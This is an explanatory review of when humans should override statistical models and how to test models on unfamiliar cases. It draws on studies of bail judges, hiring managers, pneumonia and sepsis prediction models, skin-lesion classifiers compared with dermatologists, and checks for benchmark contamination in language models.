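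Dawes, Faust and Meehl reached the same conclusion in a 1989 article in *Science*, writing that clinicians who are free to override a formula spoil more of its predictions than they fix. They described a study by Leli and Filskov in which a rule for detecting progressive brain damage was right for 83% of new patients. Experienced clinicians were right for 58% when they worked alone and 75% when they also had the rule's answer. The rule helped the clinicians, but they would have done better by always following it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought that clinicians who overrode less often might beat the formula, but said nobody had studied this properly.

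These clinicians were making predictions for research. Economists have since studied people whose overrides decided who went to jail or got a job.

### Why nobody sees some of the outcomes

A bail judge in the United States decides whether a defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge a score that estimates the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court or be arrested again. If the judge detains him, nobody learns what he would have done if released.

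This makes it hard to compare the judge with the formula. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 70, of whom 7 commit misconduct, a rate of 10%. The formula would also have released 70, but the judge released only 60 of those, and 5 of the 60 committed misconduct. The other 10 were in jail. The formula's rate would have been anywhere from 7% (5 out of 70) if none of the 10 would have committed misconduct to 21% (15 out of 70) if all of them would have. The judge's 10% lies in that range, so we can't tell from these figures which did better.

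Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. They could not observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so they tried assuming the best about all of them, and then the worst. Across that range of assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

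They got a narrower answer because the court assigned judges by shift, so chance largely determined which judge a defendant met. All the judges therefore dealt with similar defendants, and a lenient judge's outcomes show what would have happened to people a strict judge detained. If one judge had released every defendant with a score below some cut-off, her cases would have shown the misconduct rate for that group. No judge did so at every cut-off, so the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released, fitted a straight line through the 62 points, and read off the value at a release rate of 100%. For all defendants, this gave a misconduct rate of 14.7%. Repeating the procedure at each cut-off gave the algorithm's misconduct rate for every release rate they needed.

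The method depends on that line continuing beyond the data, but only a short way, because some judges released more than 95% of defendants. A more flexible line gave an estimate of 13.5% for all defendants.

### Bail judges who override an algorithm

The algorithm in this city adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age and previous convictions, and converts the totals into scores from 1 to 6. It recommends detention for about 16% of defendants. The judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release.

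Some overrides reflect a disagreement about policy rather than prediction. A judge who thinks the city jails too many people will release some defendants whom the algorithm would detain, even if she agrees about how risky they are. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they asked how many would have committed misconduct if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Any remaining difference in misconduct reflects whether the judge or the algorithm was better at ranking defendants by risk. Counting correct decisions wouldn't work because most defendants commit no misconduct, so a judge could score well by releasing nearly everyone.

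On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% of its usual level. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 points. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for any outcome among the remaining defendants, the figure was still at least 87%.

They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This figure is much less certain. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%.

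The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They may still have had other aims, which would make them look less skilled than they were, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes or weighted each offence by its cost to society. At least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group of defendants the researchers examined, including groups defined by race, age and the seriousness of the charge.

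The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. To check whether this was luck, Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. After correcting for statistical noise, they found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves, so some judges do seem to be consistently better than others. But the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. The researchers' "high-skill" group includes every judge with less than a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm, which is a generous standard.

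The judges in this group overrode the algorithm about as often as the rest and had similar years of experience, but they were less likely to be former police officers. Both groups gave similar weight to the facts that the algorithm used and differed mainly in how they used other information. The weaker judges were less willing than the stronger ones to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more willing to release people for whom a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, although such factors do predict misconduct.

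Irrelevant events also affected the weaker judges. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over their next four shifts. The better judges' release rate didn't measurably change.

These differences don't fully explain why some judges beat the algorithm. The facts the researchers could extract from the court's reports account for almost none of the better group's advantage. Most of these judges made up their minds from the written report before the hearing, so they probably didn't learn much from meeting the defendant either.

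The city developed the algorithm on its own defendants and updated it several times, so nearly all of these cases resembled the ones it was built on. The study shows that most judges shouldn't overrule a formula that suits the population it is used on. It gives less reason to expect the same result when a court borrows a formula from elsewhere, because the formula would probably be wrong more often. The version that Angelova and colleagues published in 2025 reports the same split between the 90% and the 10%.

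### What else makes judges override

A judge may override a formula without having noticed anything it missed. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they didn't. A recommendation to be lenient raised the share of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps by shielding her from some of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same.

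Elections also affect how often judges override recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. A court that pushes its judges to override less may therefore get fewer overrides without getting better ones, unless it discourages the bad ones in particular.

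### Hiring managers who make exceptions

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied overrides at 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whom they liked. The main measure of success was how long a new worker stayed, because the firms paid for weeks of training and half the workers left within about 99 days.

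Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer than the researchers would have expected without it. To measure overrides, they counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a green or yellow one. They divided each manager's count by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants and number of jobs. Without this step, a manager with very few green applicants would have seemed to be ignoring the test. Across 445 managers, the average exception rate was 22%.

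Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points), hires' stays were 6% to 7% shorter. The researchers compared managers at the same location, and the result held after they adjusted for applicants' ratings and local unemployment.

Outcomes are missing here too, because a rejected applicant never starts the job. Hoffman and colleagues partly solved this by finding applicants whom a manager passed over one month but who got a job at the firm in a later month. They compared these applicants with the people hired ahead of them. Greens stayed 14% longer than the reds chosen ahead of them, and yellows stayed 12% longer. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The case against hiring reds is therefore much stronger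 than the case against hiring yellows.

The firms' records also didn't show job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned down an offer would seem to have overruled the test. That explanation is less likely because the result held when the researchers looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as jobs. There is also little sign that managers gave up long stays for faster workers. At the six firms that recorded output per hour, exceptions had no clear relation to it.

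Hoffman and colleagues compared managers with one another, so their result doesn't show that every exception was a mistake or that no manager had useful information. They also warn that managers' judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs. Angelova and colleagues describe the research on doctors as mixed. One study found that most departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. Another found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

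### Testing whether experts know something the formula doesn't

An expert can have useful information and still predict worse than the formula. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, give an example. An outcome is the sum of a recorded fact X, an unrecorded fact U and some random noise. An algorithm sees only X but uses it perfectly. An expert sees both X and U, but notices only whether each is above or below zero, and her judgement also varies at random. The algorithm can be more accurate even though she knows something about U that no algorithm could learn from X.

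Comparing accuracy would miss this, so Alur and colleagues propose a different test. Its null hypothesis is that the expert's prediction (Ŷ) adds no information about the outcome (Y) beyond what the recorded facts (X) provide. Formally, Y is independent of Ŷ given X.

The test first pairs cases whose recorded facts are as similar as possible. For each pair, a computer swaps the expert's two predictions with 50% probability, and then it calculates her total error across all the pairs. It repeats this many times. If she knows nothing beyond the recorded facts, her real predictions should do no better than the shuffled ones. If her real error is smaller than nearly all of the shuffled errors, she probably has extra information.

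Suppose a doctor sees ten pairs of patients with matching records. In each pair she admits one patient and sends the other home, and exactly one of them needed to be in hospital. If she admitted the right patient in nine of the pairs, coin tosses would do at least as well only about 1% of the time. Pairs in which both patients got the same decision or had the same outcome provide no evidence either way, because swapping her decisions would leave her total error unchanged.

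The expert in the worked example, who lost 40 correct answers by overriding the formula in 120 cases, would often pass this test. Suppose the 1,000 cases form 500 pairs with matching records. In about 42 pairs, the two cases would differ in both her prediction and the outcome, and she would be right in about 28 of those pairs. Chance would produce a result that good about 2% of the time. The test would correctly show that she can spot broken legs, but not that she makes too many exceptions.

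Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. The standard risk score, which uses nine facts about the patient, was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the test gave strong evidence that the doctors' decisions contained information the score lacked. Alur and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy isn't enough to justify replacing the doctors.

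The test can mislead when records match only roughly. Two patients in a pair may differ slightly in age or blood pressure, and a doctor who responds to that difference will seem to have extra information when she is only using recorded facts. Using more pairs makes the test more sensitive but requires accepting worse matches.

Instead of letting doctors who pass the test overrule the score, a hospital can record each doctor's judgement and add it to the formula as another input, with a weight estimated from past outcomes. That would use what the doctors know without leaving each of them to decide how often to make an exception. It works only for information that comes up often enough to estimate a weight. Something as rare as a broken leg doesn't, so somebody still has to decide whether to overrule the formula.

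## Building a test from cases the model was not trained on

Overruling a model makes sense only where it is wrong often enough, so its users need to know how often it is wrong on cases unlike its training data. A test on held-out cases from the same collection can't measure this. Researchers have to find or make unfamiliar cases, then check that a lower score on them comes from unfamiliarity.

### Why models fail on unfamiliar cases

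Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, even one unrelated to the disease. Suppose a hospital trains a model on chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. Haze on the lungs is present in 80% of patients with pneumonia and absent in 80% of those without, so it matches the diagnosis in 80% of patients. A mark left by the portable scanner matches the diagnosis in 90%, because staff use that scanner for the sickest patients. Suppose also that the two features are independent among patients with the same diagnosis.

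Haze then multiplies the odds of pneumonia by four, and the mark multiplies them by nine. If an image has the mark but no haze, the odds are 9 to 4 for pneumonia, so the model predicts pneumonia. Whenever the haze and the mark disagree, the model's prediction matches the mark, so the model is right 90% of the time. A model that used only the haze would be right 80% of the time.

At a second hospital, staff use the portable scanner for half of all patients, however ill they are. The mark matches the diagnosis only half the time there, so the first model is right 50% of the time, while the haze-only model is still right 80% of the time. Anyone choosing between them by a test at the first hospital would have picked the worse model. The first model is also overconfident, because when an image has both features it gives a probability of 97% (odds of 36 to 1), but the true figure at the second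 hospital is 80%.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe a real case of this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on X-rays from two hospitals, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai in New York. About 1% of the NIH images were labelled as pneumonia, against 34% at Mount Sinai. The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

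Much of the 0.931 AUROC came from telling the two hospitals apart. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUROC of 0.861. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of images from these two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

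The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore overstates how much worse the network did in Indiana. Its AUROC was 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 among NIH patients alone, so it ranked Indiana's patients at least as well as it ranked those within either training hospital. A test that pools several sites should also report the score within each site.

An experiment in the same study provides better evidence. Zech and colleagues built sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% had pneumonia. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. With the same pneumonia rate at both hospitals, the AUROC was 0.739 at the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it was 0.899 at the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The network had gained a clue that helped at the two hospitals but not in Indiana.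 The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia, and the true value for the 0.641 estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.73.

The problem can also occur within one hospital. A network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its inpatient ones every time. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 33% and 41%, respectively.

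### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a model to predict sepsis. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises the best-known outside test, published in 2021, in which the AUROC was 0.63. The model caught 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had it.

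Later tests mostly gave similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies and reports an AUROC of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that one cause was the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so this predictor partly reflects the doctor's judgement and may work differently where doctors have other prescribing habits.

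Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 out of 100 at one health system and 37 at another, so the same cutoff would catch a different share of sepsis cases at each.

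All four health systems had tuned the second version on their own records, so the test patients were new to it only because they came later than the patients in those records. The study supports local tuning, but it doesn't show how well the model would perform at a hospital that hadn't tuned it. The comparison also favours the second version because, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition, which Wong and colleagues used to decide who had sepsis.

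Even a change in the unit of scoring can look like a loss of accuracy. At Emory Healthcare, one of the four, the AUROC was 0.90 when each visit counted once and 0.76 when every prediction during the stay counted separately. Two studies of the same model are comparable only if they use the same unit.

### Ways to obtain unfamiliar cases

**Another site.** Cases from a new hospital test whether the model depends on local equipment, patients or habits, though they don't show which. Most of the work is getting access to the records and labelling them. The test can go wrong if the two sites label differently. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray counted as pneumonia whenever the radiologist's report raised it as a possibility, a looser rule than the other hospitals used. The same people should label a sample from both sites under one rule. The new site also needs enough patients with the disease to give a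 precise score.

**Testing on cases from a later period** shows whether the model still works after equipment, patients or diseases have changed. This takes little work for a hospital that keeps good records, but somebody has to wait for the later cases. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that looks for COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.76 on the first set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The second set ran eleven months later than the first, but the two overlapped for most of a year, so time may not be the cause of the drop. A cleaner test would use a single cut-off date and remove patients who appear on both sides of it. Later cases can also be near-copies of earlier ones, as most of the new protein sequences in Pizzochero and Ratti's test were.

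Researchers can withhold one disease from the training data, train the model on the rest, and then test it on the missing disease. They know exactly what the model was trained on, unless they started from a network that someone else had already trained on other images. They have to train a new model for each disease they withhold, and outsiders can't run this test on a finished model. Accuracy on the missing disease is zero by design, so it is more useful to measure whether the model signals that something is unfamiliar.

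Such a test can accidentally include categories the model was trained on. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) cites an inspection that found objects from a classifier's trained categories in a fifth of the images in ImageNet-O, a collection meant to exclude them.

Researchers can alter existing images by adding blur, noise or fog. This costs almost nothing, the correct answer is already known, and each altered copy can be compared with its original. It is also the only method that lets researchers increase the difference from the training data in steps. But strong blur can destroy the information anyone would need to answer, and a model that copes with artificial fog may still fail on photographs from a real new camera.

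**Newly written cases.** For questions in words, an expert can write cases that have never appeared anywhere, to test whether a model can answer questions it has not seen before. This is expensive because a second expert should answer each case independently to check the first. The usual risk is that the writer only rewords a textbook case.

Some benchmark builders take a shortcut and keep the cases that existing models get wrong. This risks collecting mislabelled cases, because a correct answer counts as a failure when the label is wrong. Guo ran 66 classifiers on 50,000 photographs that other researchers had carefully relabelled. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of all the photographs, but for 61% of the 1,892 that every classifier missed. Careful review afterwards can help. ImageNet-A's builders had people pick out clear images from those that a model missed, and Guo estimates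 that 10% of its labels are wrong.

This shortcut also makes a comparison with experts unfair. If the test's builders keep only the cases a model fails, that model scores zero, and an expert who gets even one case right will appear to handle unfamiliar cases better.

### Unfamiliar or just harder

A lower score on new cases may only mean that they are harder for everyone. The best-known example involves ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers had used for years to compare models. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes ImageNetV2, a new set of test images collected by closely following the original procedure. Even the best models scored about 11 percentage points lower on it. The paper attributes the drop to small differences in how the images were selected, and reports that models have trouble going from "easy" to "hard" images.

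Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, checked whether people also found the new images harder. Five people learned the 1,000 categories and then labelled 1,000 images from each set, shuffled together. Because many photographs show several objects, any correct label counted. The table gives the accuracy of two of the models and three of the people.

| | Original images | New images |
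|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (model) | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| FixRes (model) | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

FixRes and person D started with almost equal scores, but FixRes lost about six points and D lost one. A simple correction is to subtract the average human drop, about 0.5 points, from the model's drop. For FixRes, that leaves more than five points that can't be explained by the new test being harder for people. Part of the original 11-point drop came from the scoring, since the models lost only 5 to 8 points when any correct label counted.

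All five people co-wrote the paper. Three had reviewed the test images more than six months earlier, but D and E had not, and their results were similar. Each person's score is uncertain by a point or two.

This method works only if the people tested are equally familiar with both sets of cases. Everyone has seen dogs and desks, so the human scores here measure difficulty. If the new cases had been unfamiliar to these people too, subtracting the drop in their scores would have hidden part of the model's trouble with unfamiliar cases.

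The labels also have to be correct. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) uses only test sets that people have thoroughly reviewed, because otherwise nobody knows what score a perfect model could reach.

Human scores can also show which part of a shift lowers a model's accuracy. Han, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues (2022), in *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier*, collected 1,282 photographs from an internet forum about skin cancer. Their classifier correctly diagnosed 43.2% of the photographs of adequate quality and 32.9% of the poor ones. Six general physicians scored 35.8% on the adequate photographs and 38.4% on the poor ones. Since the physicians did no worse on the poor photographs, the model's drop in accuracy seems to come from how it handles poor images. However, the reference diagnoses came from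 a vote of five specialists rather than from biopsies.

When the same people can't judge both sets, researchers can match cases on difficulty instead. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones right. Its original test was 80% easy cases, so it scored 84%. The new test is 40% easy cases, so the model should score 72% if only difficulty has changed. If it scores 66%, difficulty explains 12 of the 18 lost points, and the other 6 must have another explanation.

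Agreement among experts is one way to grade how difficult a case is. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, had three dermatologists diagnose each case. On photographs taken in clinics, a dermatology model was right for 82% of the cases on which all three agreed and 63% of those on which no two agreed. The dermatologists who had originally assessed the patients scored 92% and 62%, so the cases that divided the three experts were harder for both. But the reference diagnosis is less reliable when experts disagree, so some apparent errors may be correct answers.

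### A different mix of conditions

Rikhye and colleagues wanted to know why their model did worse on cases from a new source, Stanford Health Care. They had trained it on 41,290 cases from elsewhere and counted an answer as right if the reference diagnosis was among the model's top three diagnoses. The Stanford cases included more skin infections than the training data, and fewer cases of moles, acne, eczema and psoriasis. The researchers therefore drew samples of Stanford cases with the same mix of conditions as the training data.

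| | All Stanford cases | Resampled to the training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Model, clinic photographs | 73.6% | 83.6% |
| Model, patients' photographs | 70.7% | 79.1% |
| Dermatologists, clinic photographs | 78.7% | 77.3% |
| Dermatologists, patients' photographs | 87.3% | 88.9% |

The model had scored 82.6% on held-out cases from its original sources, so restoring the mix seems to reverse nearly all of the drop in its score. The dermatologists' scores barely changed, which suggests Stanford's mix wasn't harder in general.

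Adjusting in the other direction gives a different answer. When the researchers resampled the held-out cases to match Stanford's mix, the model's accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 78.9%. By that calculation, the mix explains about two-fifths of the loss on clinic photographs and less than a third of the loss on patients' photographs.

Two correct calculations can disagree about how much of a model's loss of accuracy comes from a change in the mix of cases. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 85% of common conditions and 75% of rare ones at its home hospital, but 85% and 60% at a new hospital. Common conditions make up 80% of cases at home, where the model scores 83% overall, but only 30% at the new hospital, where it scores 67.5%. Reweighting the new hospital's cases to match the home mix raises its score to 80%, which suggests that the mix caused most of the loss. Reweighting the home cases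 to match the new mix lowers the home score only to 78%, which suggests that the mix caused about a third. The loss comes from a combination of more rare conditions and lower accuracy on them, so no single percentage can describe the contribution of the mix. A study should report both calculations, along with accuracy for each condition.

The cause matters because a change of mix is easier to correct than most shifts. Rikhye and colleagues adjusted the model's scores to fit Stanford's mix without training it on any Stanford images, and accuracy rose by 4 points on clinic photographs and 8 on patients' photographs. When they also retrained the model with a fifth of the Stanford cases, chosen to favour conditions scarce in the original data, the combined gain was about 13 points on both kinds of photograph. After the retraining, Stanford was no longer an unfamiliar source, so a new test would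 need a third source.

### Predicting the new score from the old one

If accuracy on unfamiliar cases followed accuracy on familiar ones, much of this testing would be unnecessary. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that it often does. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on the original data. They stretched both axes with the probit function, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, so that a rise from 98% to 99% covers more distance than one from 50% to 51%. The models then fell close to a straight line:

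probit(new accuracy) = a + b × probit(original accuracy).

For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, the line explained 99.6% of the variation. For models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018, it explained 98.4%. In the cases checked, training a model for longer or on more data of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it.

In the figures from Shankar and colleagues, such a line drawn through ResNet50 and FixRes predicts a score of about 87% on the new images for a third model, AdvProp, which scored 93.6% on the original ones. AdvProp scored 88.3%. For person D, the same line predicts about 90%, but D scored 94.8%. Someone who claims that a new training method makes models more robust should show that those models score above the line, as D does. A higher score on the new images isn't enough, because models that improve on the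 original images usually improve on the new ones too.

The pattern does not hold for some shifts, including a change of hospital. Miller and colleagues trained models to find breast cancer in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals scored between 50% (chance) and 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the differences. A good result from one network at one new hospital, like Pizzochero and Ratti's, is therefore weak evidence about another network with the same score on familiar cases.

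Models that do better on familiar data can even do worse on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes experiments with coloured digits and satellite images where this happened when some training labels were wrong, an accidental feature such as colour predicted the label, and training continued until the model reproduced even the wrong labels. With the satellite images, stopping the training earlier restored the usual relation, in which accuracy on shifted data rises with accuracy on familiar data. A buyer can rely on that relation only if someone has measured it for the same kind of shift.

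### When nobody knows what the model has seen

All these methods assume the tester knows what was in the training data. For many language models, the developer keeps that secret, or the data cover so much of the internet that a list would hardly help. The tester then has to find cases the model is unlikely to have seen.

One option is to use cases that arose after the training cutoff, the date at which the model's training data end. A diagnosis made in June can't be in data that end in March. The tester should record the exact version of the model, because an update may include newer data, and should turn off web search so the model can't look up the answer. The tester also needs to check that the new cases aren't near-copies of older published ones.

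Another option is a private test set, whose questions and answers have never been online. Testing a model on a company's servers reveals the questions to the company, so the tester can hold some cases back and use them only once. Outsiders can't find wrong answers in a private test, so an independent reviewer should check it before it is used.

If the test has to rely on published cases, the tester can check whether the model has memorised them by giving it the first half of each case and seeing whether it continues the text word for word. Stock phrases are easy to guess, so the tester should run the same check on unpublished cases in the same style for comparison. A model may have learned the answer to a case even if it can't recite the text.

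A second check is to rewrite each case, changing the names, numbers and order of the facts, and give both versions to the model and to people who have seen neither. Suppose the model scores 88% on the published versions and 76% on the rewritten ones, while the people score 80% and 79%. The rewriting made the cases only about one point harder, which leaves 11 points of the model's drop unexplained. The model may have memorised the published cases, or it may depend on their wording in some other way. Either way, the 88% is a poor guide to how it would do on new cases.

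Researchers can also make a test set unreliable, without any model memorising it, by choosing methods for years by their scores on the same images. If that had happened with ImageNet, later gains on the original images should have carried over less and less to the new ones. The 2019 study found no such decline, so it attributes the lower scores mainly to differences between the images.

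## Image classifiers and human readers on the same unfamiliar cases

Researchers can only tell whether experts handle unfamiliar cases better than a model by giving both the same cases. Most studies that do this use X-rays, photographs of skin or pictures of everyday objects. The best classifiers usually keep at least part of their lead over experts when a familiar disease appears in images from a new hospital. Experts did better when the disease was absent from the training data. The studies disagree about rare diseases, partly because the experts often had information that the model lacked.

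### Familiar diseases in images from new places

In the 2018 round of the skin challenge, 77 laboratories submitted 139 algorithms. The laboratories had 10,015 training images of seven kinds of pigmented skin lesion. 511 people from 63 countries, just over half of them board-certified dermatologists, also diagnosed test images in batches of 30. The 27 experts with more than ten years' experience averaged 18.8 correct answers per batch, and the top three algorithms averaged 25.4.

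Every test image showed one of the seven categories the algorithms were trained on, but some came from sources that had supplied no training images. Experts trailed the top three algorithms by 11.4% on images from familiar sources, and still trailed by 3.6% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 6.3%) on images from new sources.

The algorithms' lead can shrink because they did worse or because the experts did better. For example, if the algorithms scored 80% and the experts 69% on images from familiar sources, their scores on new sources could be 72% and 68%, or 80% and 76%. Only the first change would mean that the algorithms had trouble with the new images, and the two differences alone don't show which happened. The differences also don't match the batch scores, where the gap of 6.65 images out of 30 is 22 percentage points, larger than either difference. They must therefore come from a different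 calculation or a different group of experts.

Heinlein, Maron and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Melanoma Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence*, tested a model at several new hospitals. The model, which won the 2020 round of the challenge, only separates melanoma from everything else. Between 2021 and 2023, eight German university hospitals photographed 1,910 lesions that doctors suspected were melanoma. The researchers used one hospital's images for validation and images from the other seven for the test. The model judged several photographs of each lesion, while the dermatologists examined the patient in person. The final diagnosis came from laboratory examination of the tissue.

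| | Melanomas found (of 653) | Other lesions cleared (of 918) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 602 (92%) | 618 (67%) | 0.798 |
| Dermatologists | 479 (73%) | 760 (83%) | 0.781 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two percentages in each row. The model scored only slightly higher on it than the dermatologists, but it classified lesions as melanoma much more readily, finding 123 more melanomas and raising 142 more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a melanoma than to remove a harmless mole. The study included only lesions that a doctor had already found suspicious. It would have missed any melanoma that a dermatologist took for an ordinary mole, so 73% may overstate the share that dermatologists catch in a whole clinic.

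The model was ahead of the dermatologists at five of the seven hospitals and very slightly behind at a sixth. At the seventh, its balanced accuracy was 0.615, against 0.758 for the dermatologists. Its AUROC there was 0.775, compared with 0.921 at the other hospitals combined, whereas the dermatologists' accuracy didn't vary detectably between hospitals. There were few images from the seventh hospital, so the margins of error are wide. But a hospital considering the model can't tell from the average whether the model would perform as it did at the other six or as it did at the seventh.

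Results also varied by location on the body. The dermatologists scored higher than the model on palms and soles (0.798 versus 0.649) but lower on the head and neck (0.660 versus 0.775).

Heinlein and colleagues also asked the dermatologists how confident they were in each diagnosis. On the cases with the lowest confidence, the dermatologists scored 0.508, about the same as guessing, and the model scored 0.754. On the cases with the highest confidence, the dermatologists scored 0.899 and the model 0.820. This suggests using the model when a dermatologist is unsure, but sorting cases by the dermatologists' confidence groups their likely mistakes together. Sorting by the model's confidence might have made the dermatologists look better on the low-confidence cases.

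The researchers suggest that combining the two could beat either alone, because at least one of them was right about 623 of the melanomas and 833 of the other lesions. No simple rule achieves both figures. If a hospital removes every lesion that either one classifies as melanoma, it finds the 623 melanomas (95%) but clears only 545 of the other lesions (59%), for a balanced accuracy of 0.774. If it removes only the lesions that both classify as melanoma, it clears the 833 (91%) but finds only 458 melanomas (70%), for a balanced accuracy of 0.804. The second rule scores slightly better than the model alone but misses 144 more melanomas than the model does.

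Moving to a new hospital can also change whether the model or the doctors do better. In the study by Rikhye and colleagues, the model beat the dermatologists on Stanford's clinic photographs when the mix of skin conditions matched its training data, but lost to them on Stanford's own mix. Photograph quality had a similar effect in the study of images from an internet forum, where the classifier beat six general physicians on adequate photographs but lost to them on poor ones. Anyone claiming that a model keeps its lead at new hospitals therefore needs to specify whether the cameras, the picture quality or the mix of diseases changed.

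### Diseases the classifier was not trained on

The 2019 skin challenge is the main direct comparison on diseases outside the training data. Combalia and colleagues recruited 18 board-certified dermatologists from around the world, each with at least two years of daily practice with a dermatoscope, the magnifying instrument used to take the images. The dermatologists practised on 90 training images, then sorted test images into the same nine categories as the algorithms. Each batch of 30 test images was meant to include five not-trained cases, but the dermatologists didn't know the proportions. They gave 2,460 ratings of 1,269 images in total.

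| Diagnosis | Dermatologists | All algorithms | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 65% | 31% | 62% |
| Actinic keratosis | 43% | 44% | 83% |
| Benign keratosis | 48% | 37% | 43% |
| Dermatofibroma | 50% | 33% | 73% |
| Vascular lesion | 83% | 46% | 79% |
| Not trained | 26% | 6% | 1% |

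Combalia and colleagues summarise this as a win for the algorithms in most categories. That is true of the top three algorithms, which led on five of the eight trained diseases, but the average submission clearly led on only two, moles and basal cell carcinoma. A buyer told that algorithms beat dermatologists should therefore ask which algorithms were compared. The dermatologists' scores are also imprecise for the scarcer diseases, since each batch was meant to include only one squamous cell carcinoma. The 95% confidence interval for the 65% runs from 46% to 83%.

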